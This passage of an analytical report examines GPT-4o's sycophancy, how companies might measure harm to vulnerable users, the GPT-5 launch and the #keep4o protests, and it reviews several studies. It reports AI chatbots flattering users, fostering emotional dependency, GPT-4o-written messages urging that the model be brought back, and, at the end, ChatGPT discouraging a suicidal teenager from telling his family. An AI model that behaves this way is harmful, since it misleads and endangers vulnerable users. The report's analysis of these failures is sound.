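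It also works badly when the groups that matter don't match the categories the company records. In the invented test, suppose that 4% of younger users and 6% of older users are vulnerable, and that the others react as before. The two age groups' results would then differ by less than 0.2 points, well within chance error. To find the vulnerable users, the company would have to group people by something closer to the problem, such as how often they confided in ChatGPT before the test, which means analysing very private conversations. The behaviour has to predate the test because the new version may itself lead people to confide more.

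Checking many groups creates false alarms. If a change has no effect on anyone, and analysts check 20 independent groups at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to show an effect. Statisticians can control the share of false discoveries, but stricter rules also miss more real effects in small groups. Cai and Wang propose estimating how much the effect varies overall and how much of that variation the known categories explain. If much of it is unexplained, the company would have reason to think it has missed a split, but it wouldn't know which users the split affects.

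Companies can also measure their heaviest users separately. Suppose that 95% of people send 10 messages a day with either version, while the top 5% go from 40 messages to 80. The average rises by two messages and the median does not change, but the 99th percentile doubles. Companies can check this without guessing in advance who is vulnerable. But the doubling might mean that heavy users became dependent, or that some programmers found the new version useful, and someone would have to look at the conversations to find out.

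Another option is a guardrail, a measure of harm that can block a release even when the main measure improves. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* similarly allows for a harm outcome separate from the experiment's main goal. If the company blocked a release only when emotional reliance showed a statistically significant rise, it would usually let through the version with 180 cases. It could instead require evidence that the rise is no more than 10%. That would stop this version, since the data are compatible with a rise of over 40%. But with 100,000 users on each version, a harmless update would also fail this requirement most of the time, so the company would have to run larger tests or accept long delays.

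Detecting slow effects requires a holdout group, a random set of users whom the company keeps on the old version for months. Comparing them with other users could show whether people tire of flattery or gradually come to depend on it. But keeping an old model running costs money and may deprive those users of improvements. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so a holdout group would soon be several versions behind, and it would be hard to tell which update had caused a difference. People on the old version may also hear about the new one from other users or see viral screenshots, which may change how they see ChatGPT. To learn whether someone had lost a job or neglected a friendship, the company would have to survey people, including those who had left.

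### Any default has to weigh users against one another

Even if users are split, OpenAI could fairly reply to its critics that one default model has to suit everyone, and that an average at least counts each person equally. Shirali and colleagues support this mathematically. They proved that, for comparison data, only a weighted sum of the groups' scores ranks replies consistently, and they regard equal weights per person as the natural choice. Other weights would value some people more than others, which they think requires strong justification.

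But the company must still decide what to average. In the invented test, four reasonable-sounding rules give different answers.

| Rule | Result | Release? |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in return rate | +1.65 | Yes |
| Same, but counting vulnerable users' extra visits as harm | +0.65 | Yes |
| Majority of users | At most 35% in favour | No |
| Effect on the worst-affected group | −10, as harm | No |

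Even with the sign for vulnerable users corrected, the average still supports the release, because it gives a point of dependence the same weight as a point of mild irritation. The decision changes only if a point of dependence counts for more than 2.3 times as much, and no statistical method can determine how much it should count.

Better training could reduce the conflict without removing it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score, so that a wide range would reveal disagreement. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, a standard reward model preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. A model that avoided replies with low worst-case scores did so 13% of the time and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness.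 But such caution might lead a company to drop a warm manner that many users value and few dislike.

Shapira and colleagues instead propose a small penalty on agreement, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. The penalty targets agreement with false beliefs, so it would not help decide how warm a correct reply should be. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes a method meant to serve minority tastes better, but in one test where the minority made up 1% of the data, the method's replies won 34% of comparisons by that group's standards, compared with 33% for an earlier method.

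Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should stop looking for one reply to suit everybody. Gârbacea contends that no way of combining different preferences is neutral, and that if 60% of raters want directness and 40% want caveats, a model trained on the average will fail the 40%. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) explores one technical route, inferring a new person's preferences from a few of their choices.

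Personalisation would work well for someone who dislikes emoji, but it is riskier for the people who made the average misleading, because a system that learned from their choices would give them more of what they reward. Williams and colleagues' model learned to do this for the 2% of users. Gârbacea acknowledges the dangers of manipulation and filter bubbles, and proposes letting models adapt to each person within safety limits that apply to everyone. To do this with ChatGPT, a company would have to decide whether encouraging the houseplant seller was a matter of style, which the seller could choose, or of safety.

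## August 2025: GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, users object, and GPT-4o returns

In a post a few days before it launched GPT-5, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It also said that ChatGPT would soon help users think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, instead of giving a verdict. Willison (2025) quotes the post in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* and reports a response on TikTok from Casey Fiesler, a professor. She agreed that ChatGPT should be more careful with such questions, but worried that people who already rely on it for life advice could be hurt if that help disappeared without warning. On 7 August OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

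### What OpenAI changed in GPT-5

GPT-5 in ChatGPT was several models under one name. Software called a router assessed each request and sent most to a fast model, gpt-5-main, and harder ones to a slower model, gpt-5-thinking, which reasoned at length before replying. Altman told journalists that the old menu of models was a "very confusing mess", as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. Many people had never used the menu and had stayed on GPT-4o.

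OpenAI also trained the new models directly against flattery. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the launch, says the company scored replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real traffic and used the score as a reward signal.

| Sycophancy measure | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline score (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
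| Live replies to free users | Baseline | 69% less | No figure |
| Live replies to paying users | Baseline | 75% less | No figure |

For the offline test, OpenAI chose messages that could draw out a bad reply. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), gives the same result as a fall in sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%. The live figures are preliminary and come from early A/B tests, where OpenAI checked a random sample of replies. They are reassuring, because a model can do well on prepared prompts and badly with real users. But OpenAI did not publish how common sycophancy had been in GPT-4o's live replies, so we can't tell how much remained. A sample of replies also gives more weight to people who send more messages, and the overall fall could hide a small group whose conversations hardly changed.

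Mowshowitz had criticised OpenAI's handling of the April update. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a series of posts on the launch, Mowshowitz wrote that making sycophancy subtler was a large improvement in the short term, but feared that training against sycophancy would, in the longer term, teach models to flatter in ways people don't notice.

The penalty might also have made GPT-5 colder. In the toy formula for the houseplant seller, with equal weight on correctness and liking, the warm, candid reply scores 0.80 and the cold, candid one 0.70. The penalty subtracts s times a sycophancy score from each. If the grader gives both replies a sycophancy score of 0, the warm one still wins. But if the grader mistakes some of the warmth for flattery and gives the warm reply 0.3, its total falls to 0.80 − 0.3s, and the cold reply wins when s is above a third. Training would then make the model colder without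 making it more honest. OpenAI has not said whether this happened. Mowshowitz thought GPT-5's curtness probably had something to do with cutting costs.

OpenAI warned in the launch post that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction. It called GPT-5 "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, with fewer unnecessary emojis. Users who wanted a different style could choose one of four personalities: Cynic, Robot, Nerd or Listener. OpenAI described Listener as "warm and laid-back". The company had no comparable score for emotional dependency, which it said was hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare.

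### From removal to return

When an account received GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August, GPT-4o disappeared from its menu, along with o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and several others. Old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users no notice, although developers could still use the older models through its programming interface (the API). By contrast, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show that it gave 20 days' notice before retiring GPT-4 in April and, on the day GPT-4o disappeared, gave users of the older voice mode 30 days' notice.

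On Friday, Altman and colleagues took questions on Reddit, and users filled the thread with complaints. One described GPT-5 as "wearing the skin" of a "dead friend", according to Business Today's *OpenAI adjusts GPT-5 personality after user pushback* (2025). Altman called the image "evocative" and said the team was working on a solution. About a day after the launch, he wrote "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and promised to restore GPT-4o for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. OpenAI would watch how much people used it before deciding how long to keep it.

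In a post on X the same day, which Willison also reproduced, Altman said that OpenAI would double Plus users' GPT-5 limits and show more clearly which model was answering. He said the router had been down for part of Thursday, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Later on Friday he admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities. In the post that NE Herald's *Sam Altman addresses GPT-5 backlash* (2025) covers, he wrote that users had "very different opinions on the relative strength of GPT-4o vs GPT-5". He said some love emojis and others never want to see one, and some want "cold logic" while others want warmth. He concluded that no one model works for everyone and that OpenAI needed good ways for each user to customise ChatGPT. In the meantime, it would make GPT-5 warmer.

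On 10 August Altman wrote a longer post about attachment, which he called his current thinking and not yet an official OpenAI position. Kellogg (2025) reproduces it in *Bluesky Thread*. Altman wrote that attachment to particular AI models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models people depended on for their work had been a mistake. He said most users could tell reality from fiction or role-play, but a small percentage could not. He was more worried about subtler cases. He wrote that OpenAI would be proud if people relied heavily on ChatGPT and became more satisfied with their lives over the years, but that it would be "bad" if they felt better after each conversation while drifting away from what was good for them in the long run. He suggested that OpenAI could learn how well it was serving people by having ChatGPT ask how they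 were doing with their short- and long-term goals.

OpenAI seems to have learned much of this from removing the model. An employee who posts as Roon wrote that strange things were going on with GPT-4o "on a scale I didn't appreciate" before the attempt to retire it. Roon had received quite a few messages asking for the model back, many of them apparently written by GPT-4o.

By Monday, subscribers could switch GPT-4o back on through a "show legacy models" setting, as Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. On Tuesday 12 August, OpenAI added it to every paying user's menu by default. Another setting brought back o3 and GPT-4.1, and users could choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" versions of GPT-5. Free users, who Mowshowitz estimates make up 98% of everyone who uses ChatGPT, could get GPT-4o back only by subscribing.

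Over dinner with ten reporters on 14 August, Altman said OpenAI had "definitely screwed some things up" with the launch by assuming that just about everyone would be happy with an upgrade, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reported a blunter admission. Altman maintained that only "a very small percentage" of users had intense relationships with a model, and said he himself had felt "not an ounce" of grief over GPT-4o. API revenue had roughly doubled in the 48 hours after the launch, but that money comes from developers, so it doesn't measure how ChatGPT users felt.

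### A warmer GPT-5

Meanwhile, Altman had promised a GPT-5 that felt warmer "but not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", as Griffin (2025) reported in *OpenAI says it is updating ChatGPT’s personality*. By adding "to most users", Altman acknowledged that some users had not found GPT-4o annoying.

OpenAI released the change on Friday 15 August, saying that users had found GPT-5 too reserved and professional. It described warmth as small acknowledgements, such as "Good question", "Great start" or a brief mention of the user's circumstances. It distinguished this from sycophancy, which it defined as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". The same internal tests it used in the system card showed no increase in sycophancy over the first GPT-5 personality. OpenAI added that teaching models to be warm without being sycophantic was still a research challenge.

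That definition of sycophancy is narrower than the one OpenAI had used in May, since a model can fuel a user's anger or urge a rash decision without excessive flattery. The company also published no new scores, and its comparison was with GPT-5 as launched, so the claim means only that an already reduced level had not measurably risen. That limited claim is probably true. But OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* later compared the 15 August version with an October update, and in between, the company had worked with mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to distress, which a sycophancy test could not fully cover.

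The new phrases annoyed some people immediately. *Futurism's Leave 4o Alone* complained that OpenAI had not explained how praising users' inputs differs from sycophancy. The objection is reasonable because "Good question" is a claim about the question, and it is false if the model says it regardless of what the user asked. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a developer on OpenAI's forum complained that "Great question!" was appearing in replies that had not contained it before. The update was too flattering for this developer, but many people who missed GPT-4o were asking for much more warmth.

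### Several complaints at once

Users were angry about much more than GPT-5's tone.

| Complaint | What had happened | What OpenAI did in August |
|---|---|---|
| Cold tone | GPT-5 praised users less and sounded more formal | Made GPT-5 warmer on 15 August |
| Short answers | Some users found replies clipped, with information missing | Announced no specific change |
| Usage limits | Paying users hit caps that many thought were permanent | Doubled Plus limits, then allowed 3,000 Thinking messages a week |
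| Faulty router | It failed for part of launch day | Repaired it and adjusted how it chose models |
| Lost workflows | People had built routines around particular models | Restored GPT-4o and some others for paying users |
| Lost choice | The router picked the model | Added the Auto, Fast and Thinking options |

Disappointed expectations also contributed to the backlash. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Goldman that each earlier GPT had been a massive jump and that people were upset because GPT-5 wasn't noticeably better than GPT-4.

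A single complaint often mixed several of these causes. The developer who posts as Levelsio wrote that GPT-5 was lazy, that nothing it suggested worked, and that ChatGPT would not allow a return to GPT-4o. A count of posts mentioning GPT-4o would include this one, although it doesn't mention warmth. Other users said explicitly that they had lost GPT-4o's warmth. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes saying GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had "warmth and understanding that felt... human". The same article describes users whose loss was mainly professional.

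The router makes even complaints about tone hard to interpret. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, said in a remark Willison quoted that users who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, and that the model might change within a single conversation. A user who found GPT-5 abrupt or inconsistent may have been talking to two models.

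OpenAI changed nearly everything at once, so no group of users lost GPT-4o's tone but kept their usage limits, their choice of models and a working product. If ten in every hundred paying users were angry, all ten might have missed the warmth, or two might have missed it while eight had hit a usage limit or lost o3. The complaints on Reddit could have looked much the same either way. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that people begging for GPT-4o's personality was what one would expect if OpenAI had made real progress against sycophancy. One would also expect it if OpenAI had made a candid model needlessly cold.

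GPT-4o's return doesn't show why users wanted it, because subscribers could choose it for its manner, its longer answers or its predictable behavior. Usage figures would also omit free users who wanted it but had no access. Some evidence suggests that people were attached to GPT-4o itself, since they still asked for it even though the Listener personality was available from the first day. But Listener was optional and new, and many of them may never have found it.

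The 15 August update came closer to a clean test of tone because it changed little except GPT-5's manner. By then OpenAI had repaired the router, raised the limits and restored GPT-4o to subscribers. If it had given the warmer version to a random half of users for a few weeks, it could have measured how many cared about the change and whether they liked it, but it published no such measurement.

### Blind comparisons

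Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI models, ran the largest blind comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5, with 490 paid evaluators and 850 conversations. Each evaluator wrote a prompt on something personal or casual, such as sensitive life advice or venting, and compared the two models' replies, which appeared in random order. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43%, and 9% were ties.

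Surge calls this a "clear preference" in its conclusion, which is too strong, because people were close to evenly split. With 850 conversations, the standard error of the five-point gap is about 3.3 points, so the gap is only 1.5 standard errors and could easily be chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because some evaluators judged more than one conversation.

The evaluators also marked 9% of GPT-4o's replies as sycophantic, compared with 2% of GPT-5's. Most people who preferred GPT-4o therefore didn't see its reply as flattery, though they could only mark the flattery they noticed. In their written reasons, one evaluator, who had described frustration at a lack of success in dating, wanted practical advice and disliked GPT-4o's "emotional padding". Another felt that GPT-4o had recognised the vulnerability in the prompt as a friend would, while GPT-5 satisfied only a "need for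 logic". The evaluators also found more than half of each model's replies robotic.

Surge chose prompts that would bring out personality and left out science and advanced reasoning, so the result does not cover most of what people do with ChatGPT. The evaluators used the models through the API, without the router or conversation history. They were paid to judge replies and had not spent a year confiding in GPT-4o. Surge also has a commercial interest in showing that human evaluation finds things other tests miss, although it funded the study itself.

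An anonymous developer built a website where anybody could compare the two models' replies to the same prompts and vote for one. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reported that the results people shared on social media were fairly evenly split, though nobody knows how those people differed from those who didn't share theirs. The developer had told both models to write short replies without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which", according to First AI Movers. This kept the test blind but removed the differences in length and layout that users had noticed. Mowshowitz tried a similar comparison and chose GPT-5 eleven times and GPT-4o nine times, usually hating both replies. Choosing at random would favor GPT-5 at least that often 41% of the time.

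Blind tests can split almost evenly even when some users campaign angrily. People who mildly prefer GPT-5 don't post about it on Reddit in large numbers, and a blind comparison of replies can't measure what someone loses when a familiar conversation partner changes overnight.

### August against the promises of May

OpenAI kept several promises it had made after the April rollback. It tested GPT-5 for sycophancy before release, which it had not done for HH, and published the scores. It also let users choose among personalities. On 15 August, it announced a subtle change in tone and said what it had checked.

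OpenAI's promise to treat personality as a reason to block a launch is harder to judge. The company has not said whether any of its testers found GPT-5 too reserved. Its sycophancy scores would not have revealed this, since a cold model can score very well. OpenAI had planned to try some updates on volunteers first, but the GPT-5 launch post doesn't mention a volunteer trial. Several writers had early access, including the economist Tyler Cowen, who loved GPT-5 for questions about economics and history, but people who talked to GPT-4o about their anxiety might have given OpenAI a more useful warning.

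None of the May promises covered the removal of a model. Advance notice gives a company time to hear objections before it acts. OpenAI gave 30 days' warning that it would retire the older voice mode, heard objections, and on 9 September kept it available because it was "special to some folks". Notice would not have prevented the grief, though. Anthropic gave about two months' warning before it shut off three of its Claude 3 models, and some 200 people still held a funeral for Claude 3 in San Francisco on 2 August, Platformer reports.

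Platformer argued that users deserve at least several months to move from one model to another. When OpenAI returned GPT-4o to every paying user's menu on 12 August, Altman wrote, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice", but he didn't say how long the notice would be.

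## Who protested, and what they said they had lost

Much of the protest against GPT-4o's removal took place on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected the public English posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025, when OpenAI removed the model and then restored it for subscribers. The 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts. More than half of the accounts posted only once, and the ten busiest wrote 28% of the posts. Four in ten posts were replies, most often to Altman.

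### A companion, a colleague and a choice

Two researchers read every post and labeled it with any of ten codes that fit. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, and 6% expressed both. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Nearly three-fifths of the posts received none of the codes.

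Lai describes instrumental dependency mainly as reliance on the model for work, but the 13% of posts in that category seem to include many about other things. Only 55 posts, under 4% of the total, were coded for productivity and automation, and one for relying on the model to make decisions. At least 136 of the category's 192 posts must therefore have been included for another reason. The most likely reason is a code that Lai's codebook lists under the same theme, for people who felt valued and understood. If so, most posts in the category were about being treated well.

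Loss of choice was a more common complaint than either. The coders also graded how strongly each post described it, and the accuracy figures in the paper's appendix imply that they found at least a hint of it in about 665 posts, or 45%. Some posts only hinted at it, for example by remarking that a button was gone, while others complained directly. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and called this a basic right.

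Lai suggests that the loss of choice turned private disappointment into a campaign. The idea comes from the psychologist Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of psychological reactance, that people who feel a freedom is being taken away are driven to win it back. If that happened here, users who felt that OpenAI had forced the switch on them should have talked more about rights and consent, especially those who used the strongest language about coercion. Lai tested this by searching the posts for particular words. Posts containing "forced" or "dictated" went into the top category for lost choice, and those containing "rights", "democracy" or "consent" counted as rights-based protest. A third list covered grief, friendship and betrayal.

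| Wording about lost choice | Posts | With rights-based protest | With grief or betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only implied | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Rights-based protest jumps in the last row and grief does not, as the hypothesis predicts. But the 51.6% is only 16 of 31 posts. If those posts were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. Even the low end is more than twice the rate elsewhere, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. The posts may not be independent, though, because one or two angry people could have written several of the 16.

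The word lists are a bigger problem than the small number. Lai meant to keep them separate, but the published examples give "removed without consent" as coercive wording and "consent" as a sign of rights-based protest, so a single phrase may have put a post in both categories. The list for lost choice caught only about a tenth of the posts that human coders had marked for it, so the comparison group contains hundreds of posts that complain about lost choice in other words. Lai also formed the hypothesis while reading the same posts later used to test it. Lai calls the pattern suggestive, which is about right. Reactance could plausibly explain why a campaign about a companion spoke so much of consent, but this test adds little support.

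Lai also considers why the protesters didn't move to another chatbot. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a declining service, exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). Someone who believes that Rui exists only in GPT-4o can't save him by leaving ChatGPT, so they can only complain. Consistent with this, Lai found few posts about moving elsewhere. But users who had happily moved to Google's Gemini had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o, so the hashtag would have missed most of them.

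### The reasons people gave over eight months

Wu followed the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that included GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT. The study covers 61,846 original posts, excluding replies, from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Because that was too many for one researcher to read, GPT-4o mini coded the posts using categories Wu wrote. The model found an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, or for objecting to the changes, in 22,879 posts, about 40% of those clear enough to classify. Each post could have up to two reasons.

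| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Interaction style and quality of responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and shared history | 11.4% |

The relationship with GPT-4o was the most cited reason, but it appeared in only 8,403 posts, about one in seven of those that the model could classify, although outsiders often took the campaign to be about little else. Among people who cited GPT-4o's style, 42% also cited trust or the relationship, and only 11% gave no other reason. Of the main reasons, rights were the most likely to be cited alone, in 34% of the posts that mentioned them. So some people seem to have objected on principle, whatever they felt about GPT-4o.

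The protesters' demands went beyond access to GPT-4o. In 46% of the 27,560 posts that included a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself, respond to them or take responsibility. In 42%, they asked for access to GPT-4o, and in only 1% for compensation or some other specific remedy.

Wu has so far checked the model's coding only for reasons, on a sample of 200 posts, by comparing one human researcher's judgements with the majority verdict of five AI models. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were 0.62 for trust and relationship, 0.58 for style and 0.80 for the lack of an alternative. That is good enough to show that the protesters had several common reasons, but too rough to rank rights above the lack of an alternative when the two are one point apart. The unchecked figures for demands deserve more caution.

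### Japanese, English and Chinese posts

The tone of the protest seems to have varied by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, over 90% of them from X. Attachment was the main subject of 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The English posts contained more insults, criticism of OpenAI, jokes and memes. Only six of the 150 posts were mainly about how the two models' performance compared.

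Naito's explanation is that Japanese culture encourages people to see themselves through their relationships, whereas Western cultures stress independence. The study can't test this or adjust for other differences between the people who posted, because it records only their language. Naito gives the search terms but doesn't say how the 150 posts were chosen from the search results.

The coding may also have widened the gap. Naito placed ambiguous posts in whichever category had the stronger emotional nuance, and posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese. Still, if we moved a dozen Japanese posts out of the attachment category, the gap would be 62% to 38%, so the two sets of posts probably did differ. Naito and a second coder, GPT-5 Thinking, disagreed about 27 of the 150 posts, and Naito settled those cases. That is 82% agreement before correcting for chance. The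 paper reports 0.82 as the corrected figure, which should be nearer 0.70.

Lai found attachment in 27% of English posts and Naito found it in 38%, though their posts came from much the same days and mostly the same platform. They searched for different terms and defined attachment differently. The eleven-point gap between two careful readings suggests that both figures are rough estimates.

Chinese-speaking users grieved as well. *Your 5 is Not My 4o* (Lin, 2025), a short ethnography by a doctoral student in religious studies, describes posts on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, where one user reported crying for a whole day. A comment with more than 16,000 likes suggested that before AI, religion bore the suffering people cannot bear for each other. Lin quotes posts but does not count them, so the article does not show how many users felt this way.

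Lin also noticed that GPT-5's supporters on Reddit answered the complaints by describing the critics as lonely, or as people who only chatted with ChatGPT and did no real work with it. In Wu's data, 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to the way others portrayed GPT-4o's users. This ridicule may have changed what people were willing to write. Someone who missed a companion might have complained about consumer rights or a broken workflow instead. Public posts may therefore understate attachment in some people and exaggerate it in others who are writing for an audience.

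### Complaints outside the hashtag

Reddit offers a partial check, because people could complain there without joining a campaign. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied the main ChatGPT forum. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about feeling attached to it had both been increasing since GPT-4o launched in May 2024. In the week after GPT-5 arrived, the forum received about 700 posts a day, up from the usual 125. Of that week's posts, 27.2% expressed hatred of a version of the product, objected to the removal of GPT-4o or reported lost conversations.

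Emotional use figured in at least 30.5% of those complaints. Dai and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's finding that only about 1.8% of ChatGPT use was emotional, and take the gap as evidence that a small use can matter a great deal. They are probably right, but the two percentages measure different things. If someone sends ChatGPT two confiding messages and 98 about spreadsheets, only 2% of their messages count as emotional in OpenAI's figure. If they then write one angry post about losing a confidant, the whole post counts as emotional. The gap therefore doesn't show that emotional users were 17 times as likely to be upset. Up to seven in ten complaints also showed no sign of emotional use.

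People who wanted company and people who wanted support seem to have been largely different groups. Over three years, Dai and colleagues found 2,926 posts about companionship and 2,253 about therapy, but only 364 about both. Excluding those 364, users complained that ChatGPT had recently got worse in 6.6% of the companionship posts and 1.0% of the therapy posts, compared with 3.0% of all posts. The companionship posts also mentioned personality and conversation more often. A change in ChatGPT's manner would affect those users most, since that manner was much of what they came for.

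*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) examined 668,000 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI models. After GPT-5's release, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5, the worst reception of any OpenAI release in the study. The negative share had already been rising for three years, but only by about a tenth of a point a week, too slowly to explain the jump. Users complained about losing a familiar companion, broken writing and coding routines, lost continuity and inconsistent behaviour. The mood partly recovered when OpenAI released GPT-5.1, mostly because people complained less, not because they were enthusiastic.

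*Large Language Lovers* (2026) studied Reddit discussions among people with AI companions. After GPT-5's release, posts reacting to model changes jumped, while posts sharing pictures, songs and other creative work fell sharply.

### Were the newer models colder?

Protesters often called the newer models cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, after OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. They wrote 14 scripted conversations, each with ten messages from an imaginary user facing a problem such as grief, loneliness, panic attacks or self-harm. They ran each script five times on each of three models, GPT-4o, o4-mini (a small reasoning model) and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 replies. A language model then scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six measures, in light of the conversation so far.

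| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance, but the differences in the other two rows were not. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis averaged 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more likely than GPT-4o to give advice it should have left to a professional. The Keemans conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handled risk for a loss of empathy.

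The result on crises matters, but the experiment can't show that ChatGPT was as warm as before. The instructions told all three models to "be warm", so the experiment could easily miss a difference in how warm they are without that instruction. GPT-5-mini is also a smaller model than the one that answered most people in August. And the GPT-4o in the test may not have been the one people missed. Wu notes that OpenAI's newest dated version of GPT-4o for developers is from November 2024, and that OpenAI offered the later ChatGPT version under a separate name. Unless the Keemans used the later version, they tested an older model.

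The scoring has problems too. All three models had a median empathy score of 9, which leaves little room to tell them apart. The measure covers recognising and validating a person's feelings, so a model could score well without the jokes, informality or enthusiasm that made GPT-4o seem friendly. The first author's company sells the scoring system, and the study did not compare its scores with those of human clinicians.

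The Keemans suggest that users remembered GPT-4o's best moments because its replies varied more in quality. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's, and nobody organised a similar campaign for o4-mini. The Keemans reply that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini, which may be true. Their experiment doesn't test the memory explanation, though, because its users were scripted and can't remember anything.

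OpenAI's conduct is better evidence about tone. It launched GPT-5 as less effusive than GPT-4o, accepted within days that users found it too reserved, and changed it. The protesters were probably right that GPT-5 was colder at launch, at least in the sense of sounding less friendly. This is compatible with the Keemans' finding that a newer model was better at noticing when somebody was in danger.

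### What a hashtag can and cannot measure

An average can hide a small group of people who react strongly, while a hashtag collects posts from those people and leaves out nearly everyone else. The invented example below shows how both could happen after the same update.

| Group (all figures invented) | Users per million | Change in satisfaction | Chance of posting | People who post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
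| Mourn the old model | 20,000 | −10 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Lost a working routine | 80,000 | −3 | 0.5% | 400 |
| Mildly annoyed | 300,000 | −0.5 | 0.05% | 150 |
| Indifferent or pleased | 600,000 | +2 | 0.005% | 30 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | +0.61 on average | | 1,580 |

The company sees that satisfaction has gone up. A researcher who reads the posts sees that 63% of the people writing are in mourning, although they are 2% of users. Both measurements are correct, but it would be a serious mistake to treat either as a description of users in general. Collecting more posts wouldn't help the researcher. Wu collected about 40 times as many as Lai, but from people who were self-selected in the same way.

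Frequent posters also skew the data, since accounts in Wu's data averaged nearly ten posts each. Some posts may not have come from people, because Lai kept posts from automated accounts, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues could not tell which Reddit posts AI had written.

Unlike an average, protest data can still show that some users were badly affected and record what they say they lost in enough detail for a company to know what to look for. Wu argues that companies need this information because a replacement that is better on average may still disrupt particular users. A few hundred accounts were enough to show that some people had lost a companion and others a working routine.

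Finding out how many people belong to each group would require surveying a random sample of users, including those who never post. The nearest public figure is OpenAI's statement, reported in eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*, that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day when it announced the retirement. That figure leaves out free users, who could not choose the model. Even if ChatGPT had only 100 million users a day, 0.1% would be 100,000 people, about 16 times the number of accounts in Wu's study. The hashtag therefore made GPT-4o's remaining users look more typical than they were, and probably less numerous.

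## September 2025 to January 2026: rerouted conversations and adjustable warmth

People harmed by GPT-4o had little reason to post under #keep4o. Evidence about them came from lawsuits, newspaper reporting and OpenAI's search of its users' conversations, and most of it surfaced after August 2025, while subscribers could still select GPT-4o. During the same months, OpenAI tried to treat its users less alike by moving emotional messages to a more cautious model and letting people adjust how warm ChatGPT sounded.

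### The Raine case and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a teenager from California, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. In March 2025 he began talking to it about suicide, and he died in April, aged 16. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT periodically suggested that he call a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and finally gave him practical instructions.

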